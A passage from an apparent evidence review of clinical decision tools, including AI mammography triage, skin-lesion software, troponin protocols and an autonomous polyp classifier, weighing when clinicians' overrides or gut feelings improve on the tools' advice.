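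The blog post *When the Robot Says "You're Fine" and Is Actually Right* also reports that recalls rose by 14.8%, so the trial did not meet its target for recalls. PRAIM's calculation had suggested that recalls would fall. In both studies the software removed low-risk scans, but the effect on recalls also depends on how radiologists respond to the scans it flags.

AITIC's 11 missed cancers and PRAIM's 20 exclude cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. Those are found later, often as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* indicates how common they are. The researchers ran software on old Norwegian mammograms and looked at the 70% with the lowest scores. This group contained only 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found at screening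 (1.8%), but 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers (34.5%). Two radiologists had read each of those 625 women's scans, and the cancers still weren't diagnosed at screening, so keeping human readers offers limited protection against this kind of miss.

The best follow-up data come from the Swedish MASAI trial, in which one radiologist instead of two read the low-risk scans. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women over two years in the AI group, compared with 1.76 under standard double reading. This supports removing one reader from low-risk scans, but the trial did not test removing both. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, concludes that the evidence does not justify replacing radiologists with autonomous AI.

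### What a mandatory check buys and what it costs

The human check was far more productive for skin lesions than for mammograms:

| | DERM, NHS evaluation | PRAIM, "normal" tag |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the tool cleared | About 2,090 | 154,891 |
| Readers overrode the tool | 754 (36%) | 8,032 (5%) |
| Colleagues then agreed with the tool | 307 (41%) | 6,127 (76%) |
| Patients who needed further assessment | 447 | 1,905 |
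| Cancers found | 7 | 20 |
| Cleared patients checked per cancer | About 300 | About 7,700 |
| Overrides per cancer | 108 | 402 |

Much of the difference comes from how common cancer is. About 6% of patients with urgent skin referrals have it, compared with 0.6% of the women in PRAIM, who had no symptoms. DERM's second readers were also much more willing to override it. They could pass a doubtful case to a hospital colleague for another look at the photographs, and NIHR ARC KSS describes their decisions as risk averse.

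For mammograms, the main burden is radiologists' time. If both readers spent the average 39 seconds on each tagged scan, they used about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours per cancer, not counting the consensus conferences. They also recalled 1,885 women who did not have cancer. A programme short of radiologists might find more cancers by spending those hours on scans without the tag. But a missed breast cancer is usually more serious than a missed basal cell carcinoma, so counting cancers alone overstates the value of DERM's second read.

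The NHS evaluation's economic results do not settle whether to keep the second read for skin lesions either. NIHR ARC KSS estimates that hospitals got back £1.70 for every £1 spent on DERM and could get £2.00 without the second read. In the community service, dropping it would lower the return from £1.10 to £1.00. A separate analysis of costs and patients' health slightly favoured dropping the second read at every site, but the data were too inconsistent for a firm conclusion.

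A hospital could also check only some of the cleared cases, as NICE requires for black and brown skin. It could, for example, check borderline images. Vara's software gives each scan a score from 0 to 1. If most of PRAIM's 20 cancers had scores near the cutoff, radiologists could have found them by reading a fraction of the 154,891 scans.

Dropping the check altogether would also worsen the problem of selective labels, because Skin Analytics calculates DERM's sensitivity from the cases in which a second reader overturned a discharge. Without second reads, a missed cancer would come to light only if the patient returned and someone connected the two visits. Second reads of a random sample of discharges would supply some of the missing information at a much lower cost. But with one cancer in 300, the sample would need thousands of patients to show whether the tool was getting worse.

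## Cohort studies: whether clinicians know something the tool does not

A radiologist checking a mammogram sees the same image as the software, but a doctor at the bedside can also see the patient. The case for letting her override a tool rests largely on what she notices about the patient. Her unease may come from a rare but decisive fact that the tool leaves out (Meehl's "broken leg"), or from things the tool has already counted, such as age and chest pain.

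In a cohort study, researchers can ask doctors to record their clinical impression of each patient before anyone knows the diagnosis, and then follow all the patients, tested or not. Order logs include only patients who had the scan, so they cannot settle whether doctors know something the tool does not.

### Gut feeling about sick children

The best-known study of this kind is *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2012). It followed 3,890 children who saw a GP or community paediatrician in Flanders, Belgium, after at most five days of illness. At the end of each consultation, doctors recorded whether the history and examination pointed to a serious illness and, separately, any gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they did not know why.

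Twenty-one children went into hospital with a serious infection, most often pneumonia. Doctors had judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill, and six of the 21 came from this group:

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling that something was wrong | 2 | 44 |
| No gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 |

The gut feeling had a likelihood ratio of 25.5 and raised the probability of serious infection from 0.2% to just over 4%. There were 22 false alarms for each sick child. But the likelihood ratio is based on only two children and has a confidence interval of 7.9 to 82. Doctors were also more likely to refer children who worried them, and hospital tests may have picked up infections that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

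The figure of 25.5 measures what gut feeling added to the doctor's own assessment, and a tool might have captured some of that. Doctors were far more likely to have the feeling if the parents said the illness was unlike any before it. Drowsiness, changed breathing, weight loss and convulsions also prompted it. Software could include a field for each of these. But the recorded features explained only about a third of the variation in gut feeling, so the rest was either noise or something nobody wrote down.

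A larger English study, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling*, suggests that much of the feeling comes from ordinary signs. Among 8,394 children with a cough or other respiratory infection, clinicians were more likely to have a gut feeling about those with pallor, fast breathing or crackles in the chest. After adjustment for such factors, gut feeling did not predict whether a child would come back sicker. However, clinicians with a gut feeling also prescribed more antibiotics and referred more children to hospital, which may have prevented some of the deterioration they feared.

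*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* reports that neither helped much to identify serious bacterial infection in feverish children, and that gut feeling was least helpful when it came from trainees. Doctors' sense of reassurance was more useful because it predicted that a child had no such infection.

Some rules include gut feeling as an input. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe one that clears a child only if the doctor has no gut feeling that something is wrong and the child has no breathlessness, no temperature above 39.5°C and, if aged between 1 and 2½, no diarrhoea. A worried doctor never has to override this rule, because her worry already prevents it from clearing the child.

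### GPs' suspicions of cancer

Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, pooled four studies and found that the odds of cancer were 4.2 times higher when a GP had recorded a gut feeling (confidence interval 2.3 to 7.9). Their counts also give the false alarms and likelihood ratios:

| Patients | Had cancer, with gut feeling | Had cancer, without | False alarms per cancer | Likelihood ratio |
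|---|---|---|---|---|
| General practice, Denmark | 8 of 256 (3.1%) | 22 of 4,262 (0.5%) | 31 | 4.8 |
| General practice, Norway | 58 of 1,515 (3.8%) | 24 of 3,854 (0.6%) | 25 | 2.6 |
| Abdominal symptoms, six countries | 64 of 1,097 (5.8%) | 65 of 5,167 (1.3%) | 16 | 2.9 |
| Already referred with vague symptoms, Denmark | 69 of 287 (24.0%) | 138 of 982 (14.1%) | 3 | 1.6 |

These ratios are much lower than the ratio for sick children, but they are probably still too high. In the Norwegian study, GPs investigated 89.5% of patients when they had a gut feeling and 30.6% when they did not, so they had more chances to find cancer in the patients who worried them.

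The study in the last row comes closest to an override. Every patient in it was already on a cancer pathway because of worrying symptoms, and the GP's feeling added little information beyond that. Many of the feelings in the other studies were also prompted by specific symptoms, most often unexplained weight loss, which a tool can take into account.

It would be harder to record what GPs notice in patients they know well. They described changes in how someone walked in, sat or spoke, and one recalled a patient's skin turning "a magnolia colour". Experience may also make gut feelings more accurate. In a Dutch study in the review, 43% of patients referred on a gut feeling by GPs with more than 15 years' experience had cancer, compared with 26% for less experienced GPs. But in Flanders, senior doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate than junior doctors'.

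Gut feelings are also very common. *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value* covered 155 Spanish GPs and 1,487 patients. The GPs felt a sense of alarm in 22% of consultations, so a GP who ordered a scan after every such feeling would scan more than a fifth of her patients. GPs had felt it in 59% of the cases of cancer diagnosed within two months, for a likelihood ratio of roughly 2.7.

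### Doctors' estimates and the Wells score

For lung clots, researchers have compared doctors' overall impressions directly with the Wells score. NEJM Clinician describes a study of 1,038 French and Belgian patients whose emergency doctors had rated the chance of a clot as low, moderate or high. The researchers calculated the scores afterwards. The share of patients with a clot was:

| Risk group | Doctors' impression | Wells score |
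|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.6% | 12.6% |
| High | 72.1% | 58.1% |

The doctors separated the patients by risk better than the score did. The two methods often disagreed about the same patient, so the doctors were not just adding up the same items. But even the patients they rated low-risk had a risk far above the 1.8% testing threshold and still needed a D-dimer test.

The Wells score includes an item for the doctor's own suspicion, which may also improve the score. *Which Is More Valuable in the Diagnosis of Pulmonary Thromboembolism?* found that the Wells score outperformed two scores without such an item, and suggests this as one possible reason. The review *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism* adds that the accuracy of inexperienced doctors' impressions is uncertain.

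Medson and colleagues searched their records for signs, symptoms or laboratory results that might explain why doctors had bypassed the rules, and found no clear pattern. Perhaps the doctors had seen something they did not write down. They may also have had reasons unrelated to the patient's risk, such as getting a scan sooner. At that hospital, a chest CT could take up to three hours, but was done within an hour if the request mentioned a possible lung clot.

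### Patients who look identical to the score

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a direct test of whether doctors use information that a score lacks. They studied 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. The Glasgow-Blatchford score combines nine items, such as pulse and haemoglobin, and guidelines say patients scoring 0 or 1 can go home and have further tests later.

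The researchers paired patients who were identical on all nine items and swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors knew nothing beyond the nine items, the swaps would remove errors about as often as they added them. Of 1,000 pairs, swapping added errors in 42, removed them in two, and made no difference in the rest, for example because both patients had been admitted. The doctors therefore clearly knew something beyond the nine items.

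The doctors still did worse than the score on average. They admitted 86% of patients, although only 42% went on to need urgent treatment, die or be readmitted within 30 days. Admitting everyone who scored 2 or more would have been right for 60% of patients, while the doctors were right for 55%. It would also have caught 98% of those who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 99%. A doctor with useful information can therefore still make worse decisions than a simple rule if she also reacts to things that do not matter.

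In a follow-up paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) added the doctors' decisions to predictions based on the score's inputs. This cut the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance. But the decisions did add information about borderline patients, those just above and just below the cutoff for going home.

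The extra information could come from elsewhere in the patient's record, such as a prescription for blood thinners, rather than from something only a doctor could see. A tool with more inputs might use it.

Antibiotic prescribing shows a similar pattern. *Battling Antibiotic Resistance* (2019) found that, among patients with the same machine-predicted risk of a bacterial infection, those whom doctors treated before the test result came back were more likely to have one. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) found that doctors' use of clinical information beyond the machine prediction varied widely across 194 clinics.

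### Who gets tested for a blocked heart artery

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022) compared doctors' testing decisions with a machine-learning model's predictions, which the doctors never saw. It covers 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a leading US hospital. The model used 16,405 items available when the patient arrived, including past diagnoses, old laboratory results and the main symptom, to predict whether a test for a blocked heart artery would lead to a stent or bypass surgery. The tests were stress tests and catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes a thin tube into the heart's arteries.

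Doctors tested patients in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tested had a stent or surgery. That share was 55% in the tenth of tested patients with the highest predicted risk and 1% in the tenth with the lowest. An estimated 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained.

Doctors had chosen to test those low-risk patients using everything they could see, including information missing from the records, and the tests still found almost nothing to treat. Unrecorded information cannot account for this low yield, because the test results are known. A few of these patients may have had a good reason to be tested, but the group as a whole did not.

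Mullainathan and Obermeyer also conclude that doctors leave many high-risk patients untested, which is harder to show. Doctors tested only 38% of patients in the highest-risk group. But the model had learned mainly from tested patients, who may differ from untested ones in ways its data didn't record (the problem of selective labels). If its predictions were right, testing the remaining high-risk patients would have produced 2,738 positive results, about ten times as many as doctors had found, which they consider implausible. When they added ECG tracings where available, which the doctors had seen but the original model had not included, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, including all the highest-risk untested ones.

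The researchers therefore counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of heart damage or a blockage among untested patients over the next 30 days. Commonly used rules recommend considering a test if the risk of such events is 2% or more. The rate was 1.1% among untested patients overall but 8.3% in the two highest of the ten risk groups, which contained just under 1% of untested patients.

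The doctors may have recognised the danger but thought these patients too frail for treatment. To check, the researchers excluded everyone who had had an ECG, since a doctor who suspects a heart problem will order at least that. The rate among the remaining high-risk patients was still 4.3%.

Their other approach compared patients across shifts. Some triage teams' patients were more likely to be tested, and which team a patient met depended on when they arrived. Patients were similar across shifts in age, sex and risk factors for heart disease. On average, those who arrived during high-testing shifts did no better than other patients. But in the highest-risk fifth of patients, one-year mortality was 2.6 percentage points lower on the shifts that tested most than on those that tested least, a reduction of about a third.

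This comparison does not depend on what a doctor knew about any one patient, but it assumes that the shifts affected survival only through testing. If high-testing teams had been better in general, low-risk patients should have benefited too, and they did not. A team especially good at spotting very sick patients could still have produced the same result through other care. The comparison also does not cover patients whom no shift would have tested.

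### Did the records leave out what the doctors saw?

The model may only appear to expose mistakes because the records omit what the doctors saw. The ECG result supports this, since a single missing item changed the risk estimates for nearly everyone. The 30-day count also includes deaths from any cause, some of which a heart test could not have prevented. Mullainathan and Obermeyer accept that doctors have a great deal of private information, and they do not recommend testing every high-risk patient. Their estimate of how many more patients doctors should test is correspondingly wide, from 16% to 99.5% of the number already tested.

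The objection is much weaker for the low-risk patients who were tested, and the study suggests why doctors chose them. Doctors were 16 percentage points more likely to test patients with chest pain than other patients with the same predicted risk. That prediction already accounted for the chest pain, and the doctors gave it too much weight. A model using 49 variables best matched their decisions, while the best model for predicting a blockage needed 224.

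The bleeding studies confirm that doctors know things a score does not. But Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking versus Doing*, found that emergency doctors admitted 28% more patients under their heaviest mental load than under their lightest, for the same kind of patient. Some decisions that seem to rest on private knowledge about a patient therefore reflect the doctor's mental load. Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2025), in *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes*, list time pressure, training, colleagues and financial incentives among the influences on doctors' decisions.

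### Which reasons justify an override

The best-supported reason to override the tool is a specific finding that it did not receive. An ECG change is one example, if the tool uses only past records. Other examples are a child's unusual drowsiness or a marked change in a patient the doctor has known for years, if the tool has no field for them.

Unease that the doctor cannot explain is a weaker reason, but it can matter when the tool's estimate is near the testing threshold. If unease has a likelihood ratio of 3, about average for the GP studies, it would raise a patient's risk above a 1.8% threshold only if the tool had estimated at least 0.6%. With the ratio of 1.6 found in patients already referred, the tool's estimate would have to be at least 1.1%. Both ratios may be too high, because none of the studies measured what unease adds once a doctor has seen a tool's advice.

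A gut feeling can more easily justify a step that does little harm. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend that a doctor who has one examine the child fully, ask a more experienced colleague and tell the parents when to come back. Twenty-two false alarms per sick child would be a lot if each led to a CT scan, but that number is reasonable if each leads to a second examination.

The evidence does not support overriding a tool because of a typical symptom it has already counted, or because of a suspicion that already added 3 points to the Wells score. A doctor at the end of a hard shift also has reason to ask whether she wants to override the tool because the patient has changed or only because her workload has.

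## Trials in patient care: what happens when less testing is advised

Even if a doctor's unease is informative, acting on it may not help the patient. Randomised trials can show whether patients do better or worse when doctors are advised to test less, because chance decides which patients or hospitals the advice covers. But most of these trials compare one testing policy with another, so their results describe the average patient better than they describe patients whose doctors overrode the advice.

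### The one-hour protocol in Adelaide

RAPID-TnT randomised 3,378 patients with a possible heart attack at four emergency departments in Adelaide, Australia. The trial measured troponin T, which is abnormal above 14 ng/L. Its values are not comparable with the 31 ng/L result in the 58-year-old man with chest pain, because his test measured troponin I. At the time, South Australia's public laboratory reported every troponin T value up to 29 ng/L as "≤29", to avoid prompting more invasive heart tests.

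Doctors in the standard group received results in this form and repeated the test after three hours. Doctors in the other group saw the exact values and repeated the test after one hour. The new protocol recommended discharge if the first value was below 5 and the pain had started more than three hours earlier, or if the value was 12 or less and changed by less than 3 within the hour. It recommended admission for a value of 52 or more or a change of at least 5, and further observation for everyone else. Doctors could depart from either protocol.

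*A Randomized Trial of a 1-Hour Troponin T Protocol* (2019) reported reassuring early results. Doctors sent 45% of patients home from the emergency department under the 1-hour protocol, compared with 32% under the standard protocol. The share of patients who had functional tests, such as stress tests, was 7.5% under the 1-hour protocol and 11.0% under the standard one. Within 30 days, 17 patients in the 1-hour group and 16 in the standard group had died or had a heart attack.

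After a year the picture was less clear. Lambrakis, Papendick and colleagues (2021), in *Late Outcomes of the RAPID-TnT Randomized Controlled Trial*, report these results:

| | Standard protocol | One-hour protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Death or heart attack, all patients | 62 of 1,632 (3.8%) | 82 of 1,638 (5.0%) |
| Death or heart attack, first troponin ≤29 | 34 of 1,486 (2.3%) | 55 of 1,507 (3.7%) |
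| Deaths, first troponin ≤29 | 12 | 25 |
| Functional test within 30 days, first troponin ≤29 | 10.1% | 7.0% |
| Coronary angiography within a year, first troponin ≤29 | 8.3% | 11.1% |
| Stent or bypass within 30 days, first troponin ≤29 | 0.9% | 2.3% |

The difference among all patients could be due to chance. Among those with a first troponin of 29 or less, the rate of deaths and heart attacks was about 60% higher under the new protocol (hazard ratio 1.60, confidence interval 1.05 to 2.46).

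Derek Chew, who led the trial, suspects that the drop in functional testing was partly responsible. He thinks the protocol reassured doctors and that tests were hard to arrange after discharge, because Australia's federal government pays for outpatient tests while the states pay for hospital care (the limbic, 2020). The drop is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The new group had about 46 fewer functional tests than expected and about 20 more deaths or heart attacks, so roughly every second missing test would have had to lead to a death or heart attack. The TARGET-CTCA trial, which added heart CT scans for patients in the middle troponin band, found no clear benefit from extra testing.

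More angiography could also have done harm, since placing a stent can cause a heart attack. The American College of Cardiology's *Rapid Assessment of Possible ACS in the Emergency Department* lists procedure-related heart attacks in 1.6% of the new group and 1.0% of the standard group at 30 days. However, Lambrakis and colleagues found no excess of such heart attacks over the year. The timing does not fit this explanation well either, because the extra stents and bypass operations came in the first 30 days and most of the extra deaths and heart attacks came later.

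Chance remains a plausible explanation for the 13 extra deaths. Eight were not cardiovascular, and neither a missed stress test nor a stent is likely to account for those. But Lambrakis and colleagues chose this subgroup in advance and originally based the trial's size on it, so the result is stronger evidence than a pattern found afterwards. PRESC1SE-MI, the much larger trial of one-hour testing, found no increase in deaths or heart attacks, but reported only 30-day results.

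The extra events were concentrated among patients for whom the new protocol recommended observation or admission. None of the patients whose troponin stayed below 5 died within the year. The trial therefore gives little reason to override advice to discharge someone with a very low troponin. It raises more doubt about how doctors treat borderline patients once they can see the exact values. The cardiologist William Parsonage told the same conference that these protocols rule out a heart attack but not coronary artery disease.

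### Borderline troponin in Scotland

*High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin on Presentation to Rule Out Myocardial Infarction* (Anand, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes HiSTORIC, a trial in which seven Scottish hospitals switched to a quicker pathway in random order. The 58-year-old man would have qualified for the trial, which included 31,492 patients whose first troponin I was below the laboratory's cutoff of 34 ng/L for men and 16 ng/L for women.

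Before the switch, doctors ruled out a heart attack only if troponin was below the cutoff at least six hours after symptoms began. Under the new pathway, a patient with a value below 5 could go home after one test, unless the pain had started within the past two hours. Everyone else had a second test three hours after arrival. The pathway cleared them if the result had changed by less than 3 and was still below the cutoff. The man could therefore have gone home with a second value of 32, but would have stayed in hospital with a value of 36.

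The share of patients who went home from the emergency department rose from 50% to 71%, and the average stay fell from 10.1 to 6.8 hours. Under the old approach, 57 patients had a heart attack or died of heart disease within 30 days of arriving, compared with 56 under the new one.

Although these counts were similar, two planned analyses gave conflicting estimates. In the main analysis, which adjusted for changes over time, the estimated odds of such an event were nearly twice as high under the new pathway (odds ratio 1.97, confidence interval 0.95 to 4.08). In the other, which compared the same months of the year before and after the switch, the odds halved (0.48, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.80). Anand and colleagues suggest that the main analysis was unreliable because there were too few events and the hospitals switched within too short a period. After a year, with 703 events, the adjusted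 odds were almost equal.

*Safety of Using Risk Stratification Along With High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin* (2025) looks separately at patients with borderline results:

| First troponin | Patients | Sent home from the emergency department, before → after | Heart attack or cardiac death within a year among those sent home, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 ng/L | 17,299 | 62% → 83% | 0.6% → 0.3% |
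| From 5 ng/L to the cutoff | 14,193 | 36% → 55% | 3.4% → 2.4% |

In both groups, the patients sent home were at lower risk than before. If the hospitals had simply become less cautious, that risk should have risen. The new pathway may have been better at identifying low-risk patients because it took small rises in troponin into account even when both values were below the cutoff.

Some of the improvement probably came from differences between the patients in the two periods. Only 21% of patients under the new pathway had a history of ischaemic heart disease, compared with 26% before. The trial excluded anyone it had already enrolled, so people with frequent heart trouble would have been missing from the later period. The secondary analysis adjusted its comparison, but for borderline patients the confidence interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.55 to 0.99, which barely excludes no effect.

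The Scottish results do not necessarily contradict those from Adelaide. The Scottish doctors used the same troponin test and cutoffs throughout, so the new pathway mainly changed how quickly they could clear a patient. In Adelaide, the new pathway also showed doctors slightly raised values that they could not see before, and they responded by doing more angiography.

In HiSTORIC, doctors followed all three main parts of the new pathway for 69% of patients. Anand and colleagues do not report how the other 31% fared, and those patients could have had either more or less testing than the pathway advised.

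### Patients whom Swedish doctors tested anyway

*Effectiveness and Safety of the ESC-TROP* (Mokhtari, Forberg and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to recording overrides. It covered 26,040 patients with chest pain at five Swedish emergency departments. Three of the hospitals introduced a one-hour protocol in 2018, and two kept the three-hour version. The hospitals chose which to use, so this was not a randomised trial.

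The new protocol advised doctors that low-risk patients needed no further tests, including stress tests, for a heart attack or unstable angina. European guidelines at the time advised doctors to consider such tests. Patients counted as low-risk if they had a low troponin, an ECG without new signs of poor blood supply, and a history and examination that did not suggest high risk. Sweating or looking ill counted towards a higher risk, so a doctor worried by such signs would not need to override the advice.

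At the three hospitals that switched, the share of discharged patients who died or had a heart attack within 30 days was 0.40% before the change and 0.45% afterwards. The confidence interval for the difference ran from a decrease of 0.21 percentage points to an increase of 0.31, within the researchers' limit of 0.5.

Under the new protocol, 3,602 patients met the troponin criteria for low risk. Doctors discharged 3,142 of them, and two of these had an event within 30 days. One had a type 2 heart attack, and the other died of pneumonia. A heart scan probably would not have prevented either event.

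In 157 cases, patients had a stress test or heart scan in the emergency department or within the next 30 days, despite the advice:

| Result of the test | Patients |
|---|---|
| Obstructed coronary artery, later treated with a stent | 2 |
| Diagnosis of unstable angina, which the researchers doubted | 1 |
| False alarm | 9 |
| No positive finding | 145 |

Seven of the nine false alarms led to angiography that found no significant narrowing. The two clearest true positives were patients whom an emergency doctor and a cardiologist had already judged to have stable angina, or predictable chest pain during exertion. Their doctors had a specific reason to test, and both patients waited months for a stent without a heart attack.

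These 157 tests are only probable overrides. Mokhtari and colleagues identified them from troponin results, so some patients may have had a worrying history or ECG that took them out of the low-risk group. It is also unclear what would have happened without the tests. Still, two or three useful findings in 157 tests, with at least three false alarms for each, do not support routine testing against this advice.

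Results for the other 460 patients with low troponin, whom doctors did not discharge, reflect better on clinical judgment. During the first visit, doctors diagnosed a heart attack in five of the 3,602 patients and unstable angina in 64, presumably nearly all in this group. If so, about 15% of the patients they kept in hospital had one of these conditions. However, diagnosing unstable angina is partly a matter of judgment, and doctors may be more likely to diagnose it in patients they admitted because they suspected it.

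Advice against scans did not reduce blood testing. The share of patients with two troponin tests rose from 35% to 64%. Of those whose first value was below 5, 59% still had a second sample taken, often because a nurse took it before a doctor had acted on the first result. A sample taken this way could look like an override in an order log, although no doctor had decided against the advice.

### RAPIDx AI

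The tools in these trials were fixed protocols, but RAPIDx AI tested a machine-learning tool. The trial took place at 12 emergency departments in South Australia, six of which were randomly assigned to use the tool. It is one of the few randomised trials of a machine-learning tool for heart attacks.

According to the American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment*, the tool estimated the probability that a raised troponin came from a type 1 heart attack, in which a plaque in an artery ruptures, rather than from a type 2 heart attack or another kind of heart injury. It also gave a prognosis and recommended treatment. Angiography has no proven benefit for patients without a type 1 heart attack, so if the tool put a patient in another group, it was in effect advising against angiography.

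The trial covered 14,131 patients, and its main analysis included the 3,029 who had a raised troponin and a suspected heart problem. The European Society of Cardiology (2024) gives these results:

| | Usual care | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or unplanned cardiovascular readmission within six months | 385 of 1,461 (26.4%) | 408 of 1,568 (26.0%) |
| Angiography in patients the tool put outside type 1 | 112 of 1,186 (9.4%) | 66 of 1,265 (5.2%) |
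| Death or heart attack within 30 days among all those sent home | 48 of 4,350 (1.1%) | 40 of 4,664 (0.86%) |

The tool seems to have spared about 50 patients an angiogram without visible harm. But the confidence interval for the main result ranged from 14% fewer events to 14% more, and readmissions are a broad outcome that a few missed heart attacks would barely affect. The 30-day result is more relevant to safety, though it includes many patients with a normal troponin.

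Medicom (2024) reports an exploratory analysis that left out 165 patients with a type of heart attack that is usually obvious on the ECG. Cardiovascular deaths and heart attacks were 19% less frequent with the tool, a difference that just reached statistical significance. This is weak evidence because the analysis used a different patient group and a different outcome, both chosen after the main result had shown no effect.

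Neither organisation reports how often doctors opened the tool or followed its advice. The investigators said that better outcomes would probably require greater adoption, which suggests that many doctors did not use it as intended. Some of the 66 angiograms in the AI group may have been overrides, but some doctors may have ordered them without seeing the advice, and the reports do not include the angiogram findings. *Re-engineering the clinical approach to suspected cardiac chest pain assessment* (Khan, Lambrakis and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's design and specifies outcomes at 12 months, twice the follow-up in the 2024 results.

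### Polyps judged with and without a doctor

One trial compared an AI system's decisions with those of doctors who could overrule it. During a colonoscopy, doctors usually remove small polyps and send them to a laboratory to find out whether they are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. If software could tell this from the video, the laboratory test might be unnecessary.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence vs Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Human Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* (Djinbachian and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomised 467 patients at a hospital in Montreal to two groups. In one group, software alone classified polyps of up to 5 millimetres. In the other, endoscopists (the doctors who perform colonoscopies) saw the software's answer and then made their own diagnosis. A laboratory examined the polyps in both groups, so the researchers could check the diagnoses.

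The software alone was right for 77.2% of polyps, and the endoscopists who used it were right for 72.1%. Based on the published confidence intervals, the endoscopists' involvement could have lowered accuracy by as much as 15 percentage points or raised it by as much as 5. Because the software was wrong 23% of the time, they could improve on it only if their rejection rate for its wrong answers was more than about 3.4 times their rejection rate for its right ones, and there is no sign that it was.

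The researchers also compared when each patient should return for another colonoscopy based on the diagnosis made during the procedure and based on the laboratory's diagnosis. The two schedules agreed for 91.5% of patients in the software group and 82.1% in the endoscopist group. MDedge's *Autonomous AI Outperforms Humans in Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* quotes the researchers' view that "human intervention could lead to worse outcomes".

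Rex, in *Autonomous CADx Program Outperformed Experienced Endoscopists in Assigning Postpolypectomy Surveillance Intervals*, calls this result an artefact. Endoscopists could label a polyp a sessile serrated lesion, another kind that can become cancerous, but the software never used that label. Neither doctors nor current software can reliably recognise these lesions when they are very small. Most of the endoscopists' mistakes brought the next colonoscopy forward, which happened to 16.2% of their patients and 7.1% of those in the software group. Mistakes that would have delayed it affected only 1.7% and 1.4%. The endoscopists' decisions therefore led mainly to needless early colonoscopies, with no clear effect on missed disease.

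Neither approach was accurate enough to make the laboratory test unnecessary. When the software classified a polyp as something other than an adenoma, it was right only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the endoscopists. The two groups had almost the same sensitivity and specificity, so this gap does not show that the endoscopists were better at ruling out adenomas. The gap arose because adenomas were more common in the software group, where the figures imply they made up about 71% of polyps, compared with 61% in the other group.

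The trial measured the net effect of letting endoscopists override the software's answer. The published results do not include the number of overrides or how many of them corrected a mistake. Fujifilm funded the study but had no role in its design or data analysis.

### An ankle alert and a tool that doctors stopped opening

The Ottawa ankle rules use simple signs, such as tenderness over certain bones, to identify patients who do not need an X-ray. Tajmir, Raja and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Radiography for Acute Ankle Injuries*, tested an alert based on the rules at an urgent care centre in Boston. Half of the clinicians had to enter the patient's signs when they ordered an X-ray. If the rules advised against the X-ray, these clinicians could cancel the order or go ahead anyway.

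| | Without the alert | With the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 374 | 258 |
| Ankle decisions that followed the rules | 61.8% | 92.6% |
| Visits with an ankle X-ray | 48.9% | 64.3% |
| Ankle and foot X-rays that found a significant fracture | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Clinicians who had the alert followed the rules more often but also ordered more ankle X-rays. The most likely explanation is that their patients had worse injuries, since significant fractures were about twice as common in that group. Only 26 clinicians saw eligible patients, and ten of them had the alert, so randomising clinicians did not guarantee similar patients in both groups.

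The rise in adherence is also uncertain, because a clinician who wanted an X-ray could avoid the alert by recording tenderness that was not there. The researchers compared 158 orders with the patients' notes and found a contradiction in only 1.3%. But about 88% of the notes lacked the detail needed for comparison, so the check could have missed most false entries.

The software gave clinicians a clear choice to follow or override its advice, but Tajmir and colleagues do not report what the X-rays ordered against that advice showed. Their adherence figure combines unnecessary X-rays with necessary ones that nobody ordered. No patient came back to the centre with a missed fracture, although some could have gone elsewhere.

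Doctors can also avoid a tool's advice by not asking for it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models. Over four weeks, researchers followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department. Only one unit had the system, and the study was apparently not randomised. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled answers clinically appropriate, but the average stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

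Use of the system fell from 68% to 30% during the study. Each extra hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%. A doctor with a 50% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have about a 21% chance four hours later. Yesil attributes this to exhaustion, but crowding or a different mix of tasks late in the shift could have had the same effect. The fall over four weeks may also be partly due to the novelty wearing off.

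A doctor who does not open the tool has not overridden advice she never saw, but her patient may still get the same unnecessary test. Handel and colleagues found that emergency doctors admitted more patients when their mental load was heavy, so if busy doctors don't open the tool, it may go unused when it could prevent the most unnecessary care.

### Why few trials can measure the effect of overriding

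None of these studies randomised overrides, and few recorded them in a useful form:

| Study | What it recorded about overrides | Results for overridden patients |
|---|---|---|
| RAPID-TnT | Tests and events, grouped by the protocol's advice | Not reported separately |
| HiSTORIC | Overall adherence of 69% | Not reported |
| ESC-TROP | 157 tests that probably went against the advice | Test findings |
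| RAPIDx AI | No figure for how often doctors followed the tool | Not reported |
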